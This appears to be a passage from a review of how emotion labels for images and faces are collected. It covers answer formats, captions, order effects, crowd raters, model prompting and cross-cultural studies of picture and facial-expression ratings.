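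Disagreement between viewers limits these scores too. When Chen and colleagues split each picture's 20 annotators into random halves, the two halves' votes correlated at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the votes at 0.634, the highest of the eleven. By that measure, it predicted the crowd's votes almost as well as another ten people would. All the annotation was in English, so the result applies to people who work in English on Amazon's crowdsourcing site.

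When people can tick several emotions for an image, the dataset's builder must decide how many votes an emotion needs before it becomes a label. In *WikiArt Emotions*, Mohammad and Kiritchenko collected about ten answers for each of 4,105 artworks and published the labels at three thresholds. "Optimism" appeared on 10% of the labelled images when three people in ten were enough, 3.4% at four in ten, and 1.3% at five in ten. "Happiness" fell only from 38.0% to 35.1% over the same range. A high threshold favours emotions that people readily agree on, and a program trained on such labels would see few examples of subtler ones.

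### Forced choice from a list

Psychologists debated answer formats long before image datasets existed, mostly in research on expressed emotion. In an experiment published in 1993, people looked at a facial expression that earlier researchers had presented as anger. Most called it contempt, disgust or frustration, depending on which of three lists of options they received. When the list offered anger and frustration together with other words, an average of 12.5% chose anger. High agreement in a forced choice can therefore occur because one available word fits better than the others, even if it doesn't describe the expression well.

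The usual criticism of forced choice, as summarised in *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, is that the list supplies emotion words that people might not have thought of and lets them guess by elimination. For example, someone who would have hesitated to name the emotion in a cackling face could easily pick "amusement" from a list that also offers "anger", "sadness" and "boredom". In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, participants agreed less when they named faces freely than when they chose from a set, even after a correction for lucky guesses.

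In 2001 the psychologists Mark Frank and Janat Stennett added the option "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words. People still agreed on the expected emotions more often than chance, but they no longer agreed on wrong labels. They chose "none" for an invented expression that matched no emotion. Adding four more emotion words did not change the overall pattern of agreement. Frank and Stennett accepted that the original format could artificially create agreement, but concluded that the modified format removes the problem.

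The two results don't settle how to interpret a split between similar words on a list. A person who calls a scowl "frustration" may see a different emotion from someone who calls it "anger", or may see the same emotion and prefer a milder word. In the second case, the split is weak evidence against broad agreement on faces, but a classifier that answers "frustration" is still marked wrong when the stored label is "anger". A "none" option doesn't help there either, since both words fit.

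Another weakness of forced choice is that it hides mixtures of emotions. According to *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli*, several experiments have found that people readily use more than one emotion to describe even textbook facial expressions when the format allows it. It is less clear whether they do so as often for the emotions that pictures evoke, since the MultiEmo-Bench annotators mostly chose only one emotion.

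Recent projects use different formats. For evoked emotion, Xing and colleagues had annotators pick one primary emotion from Mikels' eight. The interface did not accept a blank answer, so viewers who felt nothing still had to choose an emotion. Their list for expressed emotion did include "neutral". In *EEmo-Bench*, 15 annotators selected emotions and ranked them. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which covers videos, 15 annotators chose one or more terms from a searchable list of 130, could add a term of their own, and then marked one as dominant. Scores on these collections would not be comparable even if the pictures were. The same caution applies to face studies that compare countries, since many of them use forced choice.

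### Titles and captions

People usually see pictures online with words attached, and the words change the emotions they report. Mohammad and Kiritchenko tested this in WikiArt Emotions, where 308 annotators worked through artworks in batches of five. For each batch, they labelled the images alone, then the titles alone, and then each image with its title. The artworks appeared in a new random order each time. Annotators could tick any of 19 groups of emotions or "neutral".

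Mohammad and Kiritchenko compared the emotions the same person chose for an artwork's image alone, its title alone, and the two together. The sets of emotions matched exactly 53.32% of the time between the image alone and the complete artwork, 30.80% between the title alone and the complete artwork, and 27.20% between the image alone and the title alone. Mohammad and Kiritchenko conclude that titles play a substantial role.

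The 53% probably overstates the role of titles. Two sets of labels counted as different if a single emotion differed, so someone who ticked "happiness" and "love" at first and only "love" later had changed their answer. The title always appeared on the second viewing, and nobody labelled the same image twice without one, so it is unknown how often people would have changed their answers anyway. Adding the title shifted the overall totals only slightly. "Trust" rose from 17.1% to 19.8% of cases, "sadness" rose from 10.2% to 11.0%, and "surprise" fell from 21.2% to 21.0%. A title seems to change individual answers more than it changes the overall mix of emotions across a collection.

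Titles also made agreement slightly more common. When a label needed four votes in ten, 929 images got no label if people saw only the image, and 823 got none if people also saw the title. Dalmia, Liu and Chang (2016), in *Columbia MVSO Image Sentiment Dataset*, showed workers each of 11,733 Flickr pictures with its title and description, because their group had earlier found that annotators agree more when they see text beside a picture. Workers had to pass a short test that required both reading the text and looking at the picture.

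The extra agreement comes from information that is not in the image. If three workers read in a caption that a beach photograph shows a last holiday with a dying parent, they may all choose "negative", but a program given only the photograph cannot learn the reason for that label. Dalmia and colleagues gave their workers a sixth option, "contrasting", for pictures and texts whose sentiments conflicted. They excluded these answers when calculating a picture's score, so the score does not reflect a conflict that one worker reported.

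Text inside a picture can have the same effect as a caption, but the effect depends on the viewer's language. Chen and colleagues give the example of a packet of frozen worms with the English label "frozen ground cucumber". The picture may amuse people who can read the label but is unlikely to amuse anyone else. If raters in another country disagreed about it, the reason could be that they did not know the English words.

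### The previous picture

Annotators label many images in sequence, and each image may affect how they label the next. Affective priming, the tendency to judge something more positively after seeing something positive, would make the next label more like the last. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar cases must soon end, would make it less like the last. Economists have found the second pattern in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

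Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, tested both on faces. They used software to blend photographs of actors into series of faces ranging from angry or sad to happy. Online workers, 94% of them in the United States, rated each face on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

In the main experiment, a neutral face followed two, three or four positive faces for some workers and the same number of negative faces for others. With runs of two, 57% of the neutral faces received a higher average rating after positive faces than after negative ones, and 31% received a lower one. The figures were 50% and 43% with runs of three, and 58% and 38% with runs of four. These results lean towards priming, but each face had only about ten ratings per condition, and no single face showed a statistically significant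 difference. Some faces were consistently rated lower after positive faces, perhaps because they looked gloomy by comparison.

Random shuffling did not reliably remove the order effect. Shen and colleagues tried ten shuffled orders and compared each neutral face's rating with the run of positive or negative faces before it. Four orders showed a significant positive correlation, between 0.19 and 0.33. Three of the other six showed a weak negative one. The effect therefore varied with the shuffle, and a dataset builder who uses only one can't tell whether it has an order effect.

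They also found that a worker's rating correlated with their previous one, with a correlation between 0.06 and 0.13. Priming could cause this, but so could a worker's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The effect of order on the average label looks small, but it could matter for datasets labelled by very few people. Shen and colleagues point to one in which two annotators labelled 36,000 examples, and two people are too few for the effects of their different rating histories to cancel out.

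A shared order can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In another of the experiments, 49 workers saw the same 40 faces, either in one shared order or in one of five shuffled orders. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.250 for the shared order and 0.219 for the shuffled ones. The gap is modest, and a second measure of disagreement showed no significant difference. If the gap is real, some of the agreement in a dataset with a fixed order comes from raters' judgments drifting in the same direction.

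### Crowd workers and laboratory volunteers

Psychologists collected their classic picture ratings in supervised sessions, while builders of AI datasets mostly use anonymous online workers. *Reliability of crowdsourcing as a method for collecting emotions labels on pictures* (Korovina, Baez and Casati, 2019) compared the two methods on 60 pictures from the International Affective Picture System, a widely used psychology set. The online workers rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the viewer feels) from 1 to 9, as the original volunteers had.

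One crowd came from English-speaking countries and had the platform's top reputation level. The other came from the rest of the world, had a lower reputation level and earned half as much. For valence, both crowds' averages agreed with the laboratory's at above 0.94, where 1 means identical ratings. A stable average took three ratings per picture for valence and about eight for arousal. The better-paid crowd agreed with the laboratory less well on arousal (0.74) than the lower-paid crowd (0.89), because it consistently reported feeling more stirred up. Both crowds' dominance ratings were poor.

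Fatigue or boredom may matter as much as the setting. Workers could stop after 20 pictures or rate all 60. Among those who rated all 60, agreement with the laboratory ratings stayed high for valence (0.92) but fell to 0.43 for arousal. Those who continued may also have differed from those who stopped.

Individual viewers could disagree even when average ratings agreed well. About three quarters of the pictures had a single peak in their valence ratings, but only 40% to 50% did for arousal. Pictures of a demolished building and of a couple in a sensual pose each left some people calm and excited others. The building's average arousal rating was 5, but hardly any viewers rated it near that. People who reacted strongly to one picture tended to react strongly to others on the same theme, such as violence, sport or children, so these splits reflect lasting differences between people more than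 carelessness.

The crowds' valence ratings differed most from the laboratory's for pictures of nudity and illness. Both crowds rated pictures of a woman posing with a bare breast and of a breast cancer survivor more negatively than the laboratory volunteers had, especially the cheaper, more international crowd. The two crowds differed in country, pay and reputation at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of culture from those of pay and reputation. The results do suggest that crowd ratings of valence can replace laboratory ratings for most pictures, but not for the few subjects on which norms differ.

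### The same question put to a model

The format of the question also affects how well multimodal models seem to match human labels. Bhattacharyya and Wang tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, and all of them did worse when the prompt did not list the possible emotions. Putting the negative emotions first in the list lowered the scores of the open models and left GPT-4o's unchanged. The models tended to mistake negative pictures for positive ones when given a list, but most of them made the opposite mistake without one.

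More recent models also have this problem. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) re-examined EmoNet-Face-HQ, a test of expressed emotion that uses 2,500 AI-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. The test's creators had concluded that multimodal models did no better on average than random guessing.

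One prompt required the model to name exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 it had not detected, and each of these counted against it. Hallmen and colleagues rescored the published answers on the five emotions on which experts agreed best, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the 25-emotion prompt and 0.432 with another prompt that included worked examples and did not specify how many emotions to name. Agreement between two experts was 0.468.

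Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven freely available models one yes-or-no question per emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger. They used the probability the model assigned to "yes" rather than its written answer. On the same faces and ratings, average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553, and all eleven models exceeded the experts' 0.468. About half the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using the probability.

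Yes-or-no questions let EmoSet's builders avoid asking about other emotions, but they worked well here because the models answered one for every emotion on the list. The models beat individual experts, but only one exceeded the 0.563 that Hallmen and colleagues got by using the average of three experts to predict the fourth. On photographs of real people posing expressions, the gain from the new format was small and varied from model to model.

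## Experiments that show the same pictures to people in several countries

Psychologists have often isolated concept shift by showing two populations the same faces or the same photographs that evoke emotion. Some studies report large cultural differences and others report none, partly because they differ in size, choice of pictures and what they count as a difference.

### Photographs that evoke emotion

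Most comparisons use the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a set of 1,182 colour photographs of subjects such as animals, landscapes, violence and nudity. Its norms are the average valence and arousal ratings given by American students. Researchers in other countries use these norms to choose pictures, for example when they need a mildly unpleasant one.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults*, tested whether those norms hold in China. They had 120 students at Zhejiang University rate 816 of the pictures from 1 to 9, and compared their ratings with those of 100 students in Florida, separately for men and women.

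| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with different valence ratings | 259 (31.74%) | 165 (20.22%) |
| of these, rated less pleasant in China | 194 | 130 |
| Pictures with different arousal ratings | 101 (12.38%) | 130 (15.93%) |
| of these, rated less stirring in China | 46 | 23 |

Testing 816 pictures at the 5% significance level would flag about 41 by chance. Huang and colleagues therefore counted a difference only when its p-value was below 0.00006 (0.05 ÷ 816). With about 50 women from each country, a difference has to be at least roughly 0.8 standard deviations to meet that threshold, so the counts leave out many smaller differences.

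The clearest difference was over erotic pictures. Chinese women's average rating was below 5, the unpleasant side of the scale, for 67 of 100 such pictures, compared with 31 for American women. Chinese women gave their highest ratings here to weddings and romantic scenes without nudity, while American women often gave theirs to nudes. Chinese and American men hardly differed, with averages below 5 for 15 and 17 of the pictures. Across all 816 pictures, the average was below 5 for 464 among Chinese women and 391 among American women, so a developer who swapped one group's averages for the other's would change whether at least 73 pictures counted as negative.

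The groups differed in more than country. The American ratings date from 2001 and the Chinese ones from 2012, and attitudes to nudity, for example, may have changed in either country in between. Huang and colleagues also excluded smokers, drinkers, left-handed people and anyone with a psychiatric history, while the American survey was less strict. They acknowledge that their results may overestimate the cultural difference.

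Riegel, Moslehi and colleagues (2017), in *Nencki Affective Picture System*, reached the opposite conclusion. They showed 170 photographs from NAPS, a newer Polish set, to 40 students in Tehran and 39 European students in Warsaw, 30 of them Polish. Valence ratings averaged 4.71 in Tehran and 4.87 in Warsaw, and arousal ratings averaged 3.41 and 3.40. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.083 and 0.956), and the groups did not differ significantly on any of Ekman's six emotions.

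The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in valence. Its main test compared the personal averages of 40 people with those of 39, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. Riegel and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.4, and a study of this size would miss a true gap that large about six times in ten. For arousal, the measured gap was almost zero, and the data make a true gap of more than about 0.45 standard deviations unlikely.

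Comparing overall averages can also hide disagreement about particular pictures, because higher ratings for some cancel out lower ratings for others. Riegel and colleagues compared the groups picture by picture and found some significant differences. But they made 1,360 comparisons (170 pictures on eight scales) at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 68 significant differences, so these results don't settle whether the groups disagreed about particular pictures.

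The choice of pictures and people also made a difference between the groups less likely. NAPS excludes pictures with culture-specific items or well-known places, and the 170 used here included no highly arousing pleasant pictures, a category that includes many erotic photographs. The Iranian volunteers had to be proficient in English because the whole task was in English. Riegel and colleagues suggest that Western influence on such students may explain part of the similarity.

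A larger study in Malaysia, *Is a picture worth the same emotions everywhere?* (Berezina, Lee and colleagues, 2024), did find a gap. It collected ratings for all 1,356 NAPS pictures from 409 Malaysians, mostly students and university staff, who rated 35 pictures each. Average valence was 4.97, against 5.40 in the original European ratings, while arousal was slightly higher (5.20 against 5.10). Both differences were statistically significant, although the arousal gap is only a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale. Berezina and colleagues treated each picture as a case, and with over a thousand cases even a tiny gap can be significant. Riegel and colleagues had 79 cases because they treated each person as one.

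The Malaysian averages are less reliable for single pictures because some pictures had only five ratings. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points, an average of five has a typical error of about 0.7, larger than the gap between the two populations. Berezina and colleagues also reworded the questions to make them clearer to non-native speakers of English, for instance changing "Confronted with this image, you are feeling" to "This picture makes me feel", so some of the gap may come from the wording.

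### Strong correlations with different averages

Ratings from two countries can correlate strongly even when one country's are consistently lower. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

r = covariance of A and B ÷ (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

In this invented example, country B rates every picture 0.8 points lower than country A. The calculation first subtracts each country's own average, so this constant gap doesn't affect the result.

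| Picture | Valence in A | Valence in B |
|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Barking dog | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Empty street | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Loaf of bread | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Laughing baby | 8.0 | 7.2 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but if 5 is the dividing line, the empty street is pleasant in A and unpleasant in B. The correlation could also be 1 if people in B gave milder ratings at both ends of the scale, because a difference in spread doesn't affect it.

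A correlation can also be high when countries disagree about many individual pictures, provided the set ranges from horrifying to delightful. Suppose two countries' shared valence has a standard deviation of 1.7 points across pictures, and each country's ratings vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The correlation is then about 0.89, yet the two countries' ratings differ by more than a point for roughly a quarter of the pictures.

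In *A Systematic Review of International Affective Picture System (IAPS) around the World*, Branco, Gonçalves and Bermúdez i Badia (2023) reviewed 69 studies with 19,463 participants. They concluded that ratings from other countries mostly correlate strongly with the American norms, but that average levels often differ. Their summary lists 24 comparisons between the norms and samples outside the United States. Valence was lower than the norms in four, higher in one and no different in 19. Arousal was higher in ten, lower in four and no different in ten.

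Arousal ratings can also differ between studies in the same country. One Chilean sample gave higher ratings than the American norms and another gave lower ones, though the two samples saw different pictures, which may explain some of the difference. People who share a language and ancestry can differ too. In a study from Serbia, members of the country's Hungarian minority gave higher arousal ratings than Hungarians in Hungary, and their ratings correlated most strongly with those of their Serbian neighbours.

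Some of the differences between countries' ratings may come from the pictures themselves. Researchers in South Africa replaced some IAPS photographs with ones showing more local subjects and more diverse people. South Africans' ratings of the new set were closer to the American norms than their ratings of the original pictures, especially for valence. Some people may have rated the original photographs differently because the scenes were foreign to them, though they would react to an equivalent local scene much as Americans do.

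The review includes less evidence about people outside universities, because some or all participants were students in 53 of the 69 studies. Branco and colleagues note that most of the studies come from richer countries, so there is little evidence on how most of the world's population would rate the pictures.

Researchers often attribute differences in rating levels between countries to collectivist norms, which are supposed to restrain emotion in many Asian countries. Restraint could explain the lower valence ratings in Malaysia, but it should also lower arousal ratings, and samples from China, India and Malaysia all gave higher arousal ratings than the American norms. Berezina and colleagues also mention that Malaysian participants may have felt strongly but avoided the ends of the scale. Ratings alone can't distinguish weaker feelings from cautious use of the scale.

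### Shifts that recalibration can and cannot correct

A comparison of Japan and Portugal shows one difference that a simple correction could remove and another that it could not. Gomes, Benrós and Semin (2023), in *Validation of the open biological negative image set for a Portuguese population*, used 200 images, mostly of animals, that Japanese researchers had chosen to elicit disgust, fear or neither. They asked 101 Portuguese adults the same questions as the original Japanese study.

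Average valence was 4.40 in Japan and 5.23 in Portugal. The gap was about the same for disgusting, frightening and other images, which is consistent with Japanese raters generally giving lower ratings. A developer could remove most of the gap by adding about 0.8 to each Japanese average.

Arousal followed a different pattern:

| Images | Average arousal, Japan | Average arousal, Portugal |
|---|---|---|
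| Disgusting | 5.65 | 4.55 |
| Frightening | 6.15 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 3.70 | 4.00 |

Subtracting 1.1 from every Japanese rating would bring the first two rows close to the Portuguese figures, but it would lower the third to 2.60, much further from the Portuguese figure than before. In Portugal, arousal ratings rose as images became either more pleasant or more unpleasant, while in Japan they rose only as images became more unpleasant. Malaysian raters of the NAPS pictures showed a pattern similar to the Japanese one, rating the most pleasant pictures calmest, whereas Europeans rated both extremes as arousing. A correction for arousal would therefore have to depend on how pleasant the image is.

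The two countries agreed better on emotion words. When Gomes and colleagues grouped the images by the words people chose, only 24 of the 200 (12%) fell into different groups in Japan and Portugal. Thirteen of those were in the disgust group in Japan and the fear group in Portugal, and would count as negative in both countries. The other 11 moved into the "neither" group in Portugal. Part of this agreement came from the short list of options. In a second study, 195 Portuguese students chose from Ekman's six emotions or "neither", and some images formed a separate group associated with happiness. The first study's list had no word for happiness, so it could not have shown whether the countries differed over which animals are delightful.

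Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, also found closer agreement on emotion words than on scales, using 2,185 short videos. In their study, 1,332 people, mostly in North America and Europe, answered in English, and 61 people answered in Japanese. Like Wong and colleagues in their study of face videos, they corrected the correlations between languages for noise within each language. The corrected correlations were above 0.9 for several emotions, including amusement, fear and sadness, compared with 0.74 for valence and −0.065 for arousal.

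Taken literally, the arousal figure means that knowing which videos stirred up English speakers would not help predict which ones stirred up Japanese speakers. That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect match on fear and amusement. One reason to doubt the figure is that Cowen and colleagues had only 1,797 Japanese ratings of valence and arousal, fewer than one per video. Another is that an IAPS study in Branco and colleagues' review found positive correlations between Japanese and American ratings. The Japanese arousal question may also have had a slightly different meaning from the English one.

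### Japanese and American faces

Experiments with faces usually measure expressed emotion and most often compare Japan and the United States. Some use JAFFE (the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset), a set of photographs that Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba made in 1996. Ten Japanese women posed Ekman's six emotions and a neutral face, watching their own reflection and pressing the shutter themselves. Nobody coached them to copy a standard expression, and the team kept nearly all the photographs.

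Sixty Japanese women then rated each photograph for all six emotions. Lyons (2021) reports in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that the highest-rated emotion matched the one the poser had been asked to show for every happy pose, 97% of the sad poses and 80% of the angry ones. It matched for only 25% of the fear poses, which the raters more often saw as surprise or disgust. Gyoba had warned the team that Japanese viewers do not reliably recognise posed fear. A "fear" label based on the poser's intention may therefore be wrong even for viewers from the poser's own country.

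In a later study, Americans and Japanese judged the same photographs. In one anger pose, 82% of the Japanese participants and 34% of the Americans saw anger. In one disgust pose, 66% of the Japanese and 18% of the Americans saw disgust. Lyons chose these two photographs as examples of cultural specificity, so they do not show the average gap. Both were of Japanese women, and these two results alone can't show whether the Americans were worse at reading expressions in general or only less familiar with how these women expressed anger and disgust.

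Matthew Dailey, who worked on the comparison with Lyons, tested the second explanation by adding American faces. Each group did better on expressions posed by people from its own country. Dailey and colleagues then trained a neural network on either Japanese or American expressions, and it also did better on expressions from the culture it was trained on. The network has no national character or social norms, so familiarity with one country's expressions is enough to produce such an advantage. A commercial emotion classifier trained mostly on American faces would likewise do better on American expressions.

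Cowen and colleagues measured how large such a loss can be, and how much of it comes from the strength of expressions. Their participants recorded their own faces by webcam while watching the videos. The team trained a statistical model to predict, from the average facial reaction to a video, what people on average reported feeling. They then compared the predictions with the actual reports:

| Training and test | Correlation, original expressions | Correlation, after rescaling |
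|---|---|---|
| Trained on US faces, tested on Japanese faces | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Trained on Japanese faces, tested on US faces | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Models trained and tested in the same country reached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The American model did not work on Japanese faces until the team rescaled each type of expression to have the same average and spread in both countries. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan, so an American model may miss a faint Japanese smile even if it has the same meaning.

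Rescaling expressions is a form of recalibration because it applies the same adjustment to every face. It requires recordings of Japanese faces but no emotion labels for them. However, when Cowen and colleagues scored the models, they also adjusted the Japanese emotion ratings to fit the English ones, to allow for imperfect translation. A developer would need some Japanese labels to copy that step.

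The recordings were not entirely spontaneous, because the team told everyone to use their face expressively so that others could understand their feelings. The team added this instruction after some volunteers in a trial run said they had suppressed their reactions. People in the two countries may have followed it to different degrees. The facial measurements also came from American raters and from a program trained on labels by English speakers in India. Cowen and colleagues checked that Japanese faces physically moved less, so the difference in intensity doesn't depend only on how outsiders saw the faces.

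### Larger surveys of facial expressions

Two studies have looked for expressions with the same meaning in many countries, without starting from Ekman's six emotions. Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), in *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, began with 14 facial muscle movements, such as raising the inner brows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. They translated 821 English words for feelings into Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian, collected 7.2 million face images through search engines in 31 countries, and used software to identify the movements in each image.

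Only 35 combinations appeared at least 100 times in all five languages. Another eight met that threshold in only some of the languages, two of them only in English. By this count, most common expressions are shared. The search would have missed expressions that people seldom photograph or put online, and it used an English list of feelings.

Srinivasan and Martinez then had 150 online workers, 30 for each language, name the emotion in 50 pictures of each shared expression, in their own words. For 34 of the 35 expressions, the most common answer was the same in every language. Chinese and Farsi speakers most often called the remaining expression fear, while English speakers called it sadness and Russian and Spanish speakers called it surprise. Half of the 34 matches were varieties of happiness, which people rarely confuse with anything else. The researchers also merged related words before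 counting, such as "irritated" into "anger", and this increases agreement.

The most common label for an expression can be the same in every language even when many viewers choose other labels. Sadness was the most common label for a lowered brow in all five languages, but it made up only about 22% of the answers. Agreement was highest for a wide-eyed, open-mouthed expression, which about 60% labeled as anger. People agreed more on valence, meaning whether an expression was positive or negative, with the most common choice getting between 46% and 89% of the answers. They hardly agreed on arousal, even with other speakers of their own language. For the eight less widespread expressions, viewers agreed on valence but mostly not on an emotion word, even in the countries where the expressions were common.

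In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to remove two other sources of bias. The first is that viewers may read a face differently because of the pictured person's age, sex or race, or because of the background. The second is that translating a list of emotion words assumes that, for example, "anger" and the Spanish "enojo" mean the same thing.

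In one study, researchers showed 4,659 photographs of faces to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants photographed themselves imitating each face they saw and rated what they thought the person was feeling, choosing from 48 emotions and mental states and scoring each choice from 0 to 100. This produced 423,193 imitations, and about 15 people per country responded to each original picture. Another 7,957 people then rated imitations made by others in their own country.

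Brooks and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the average ratings of an original expression in each country from a person's imitation of it. Pictures were assigned to imitators at random, so an imitator's age or race did not help predict the ratings, and the network could learn only from facial movements. It predicted 288 numbers, 48 for each of the six countries, and had no information about which words were translations of each other. If it linked the same movement to "anger" in the United States and "enojo" in Venezuela, it had learned to do so from people's ratings.

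The researchers then ran the network on the original photographs, which it had not seen, and compared its predictions with the human ratings. They found 28 dimensions, each a pattern of facial movement with a distinct meaning in at least one country. They describe 21 as showing strong evidence of universality, but the evidence varies within that group:

| Result | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
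| Direct translations of the same word in all six countries | 12 | anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, triumph |
| Very similar words | 4 | love and romance, contemplation and doubt |
| Same meaning, but not statistically significant in Ethiopia | 5 | calmness, confusion, interest |
| Some difference in meaning | 7 | awkwardness, determination |

Ethiopia had by far the smallest sample, with 149 people imitating faces and 78 rating imitations, so the five weaker results may reflect a lack of data. They still support universality less strongly than the first 12. Among the seven expressions that differed, one was linked to awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. The average pattern across the six countries accounted for 63% of the variation in each country's pattern. The remaining 37% combines cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling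 error, and Brooks and colleagues can't say how much each contributes.

The study covers more expressions and controls for more biases than the earlier work. However, all the participants had a computer with a webcam, and those in India, South Africa and the United States all answered in English. The results also concern averages, so the network could predict the average rating of an expression well even if viewers in every country disagreed about it. Because people were judging photographs, the ratings reflect what an expression conveys to others, which Brooks and colleagues distinguish from what the person making it feels.

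Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen, the study's first and last authors, work for Hume AI, which sells emotion models and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that software can read expressions in much the same way everywhere. Cowen also led the video study. The team has published its summary data and code, so other researchers can check the statistics, and offers the images to non-commercial researchers on request.

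### The dispute over universal expressions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known critic of the idea that facial expressions of emotion are universal. She and four colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they conclude that the way people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, between situations and between individuals in the same situation, and that a scowl often means something other than anger. Barrett argues that people learn emotion concepts from their culture and use them, together with the context, to interpret a face.

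Defenders of universality start from Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea and from later studies in which people in many countries matched faces to emotion words, usually by forced choice. Cowen and the psychologist Dacher Keltner, who worked on both the imitation and the video study, defend a newer version, which replaces six separate emotions with many expressions that blend into one another. They argue that most of these expressions have similar meanings across cultures. Their evidence includes the 21 shared dimensions and the rescaled models. A model trained in the other country explained 16% of what a model trained in the same country could before rescaling, and 81% after. They also cite a 2021 study of millions of online videos, which found that 16 kinds of expression appeared in similar situations around the world.

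Barrett responded to the video study with a commentary in *Nature*, and critics have asked whether English emotion words have exact equivalents in other languages. Brooks and colleagues point out that the software in the video study had learned its categories from one culture's ratings. Their imitation study partly addresses this objection by training on each country's ratings separately. But it still began with a single list of 48 concepts, so it could not have revealed a Chinese or Amharic concept with no counterpart on that list.

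Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of agreement. In Srinivasan and Martinez's study, the most common word for the lowered brow matched across five languages, but nearly four in five answers were some other word. It is reasonable to stress the match when asking whether cultures share a tendency, but the other answers matter more for predicting how a particular viewer will label a particular face. Aleix Martinez is an author of both that study and Barrett's review, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

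Nearly all the participants in these large studies were internet users, who could have learned similar readings of a face from the same films and emoji. Their agreement therefore does not by itself show that expressions are innate. Studies of isolated communities, such as the Hadza hunter-gatherers, provide more direct evidence on this question, but their results depend partly on the answer format. Whether people inherited or learned a shared reading matters less to a developer who needs labels that hold in several modern countries.

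The two sides disagree less about whether a face reveals what someone feels. Using one person's recorded reaction to a video, Cowen and colleagues could predict the average viewer's feelings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. The much higher figures of 0.70 and 0.80 came from averaging many faces. Cowen and colleagues also compared people's reports with their own expressions, those of others in the same country and those of people in the other country. About 70% of the link between expression and reported feeling was specific to the individual, and about a tenth or less was shared only with people in the same country.

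## Studies of who the annotators are and whom they judge

Studies that compare countries recruit raters from each one, but builders of training datasets mostly take whoever signs up on a crowdsourcing site, and those people may be mostly young, female or from a few countries. Several studies have measured how much the mix of annotators changes the labels. Others have examined whether the labels also depend on who is pictured, since annotators may read the same smile differently on a man and on a woman.

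### What datasets report about their annotators

Dataset builders differ widely in what they record about annotators. Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, checked three collections of recordings, MOSEI, CH-SIMS and SEWA, and found no demographic details about the annotators of any of them. The table compares these with three collections that have fuller descriptions of their annotators: FindingEmo (photographs of social scenes), a set of disaster photographs, and BoLD (film clips in which annotators judge a character's emotions).

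| Collection | Items | Annotators per item | Reported about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | 23,453 | 3 | no demographics |
| CH-SIMS | 2,281 | 3 | no demographics |
| SEWA | 1,990 | 5 | no demographics |
| FindingEmo | 25,869 | 1 | country, age, gender |
| Disaster photographs | 4,003 | 5 intended | world region |
| BoLD | 9,876 | 5 intended | country, age, gender, ethnicity |

Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2024) paid 655 people to label about 50 web photographs each for *FindingEmo*. The annotators came from 49 countries, but 62% were from South Africa (176), Poland (127) and Portugal (104), and the group skewed heavily towards people in their early twenties. The researchers checked annotators against reference answers, as EmoSet's admission test did, using five pictures chosen for being unambiguous.

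Each public image in FindingEmo has a single label, so nobody can measure agreement on these images. The team withheld another 1,525 images, each labelled by two to eight annotators. All annotators chose the same one of eight emotion groups for only 26.2% of the usable ones, even though more than a third of the 1,525 had just two or three annotators. When annotators disagreed, they chose opposite emotions for 15.5% of the images, most often anger and fear or anticipation and surprise. A second annotator would probably have labelled a large share of the public images differently.

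South Africans supplied roughly 8,800 labels and Poles about 6,350, enough to estimate whether one group has a response tendency, such as choosing joy more often. But no public image has labels from both countries, so the data cannot be used to tell whether the two groups read the same picture differently.

The instructions may also have concealed disagreement among annotators. Mertens and colleagues asked annotators to label the emotion of the whole scene, regardless of their own political or religious views. As an example, they described a Black Lives Matter protest as typically negative, whether or not the annotator supports the movement. Annotators who follow such an example will agree more, partly because they have adopted the researchers' reading.

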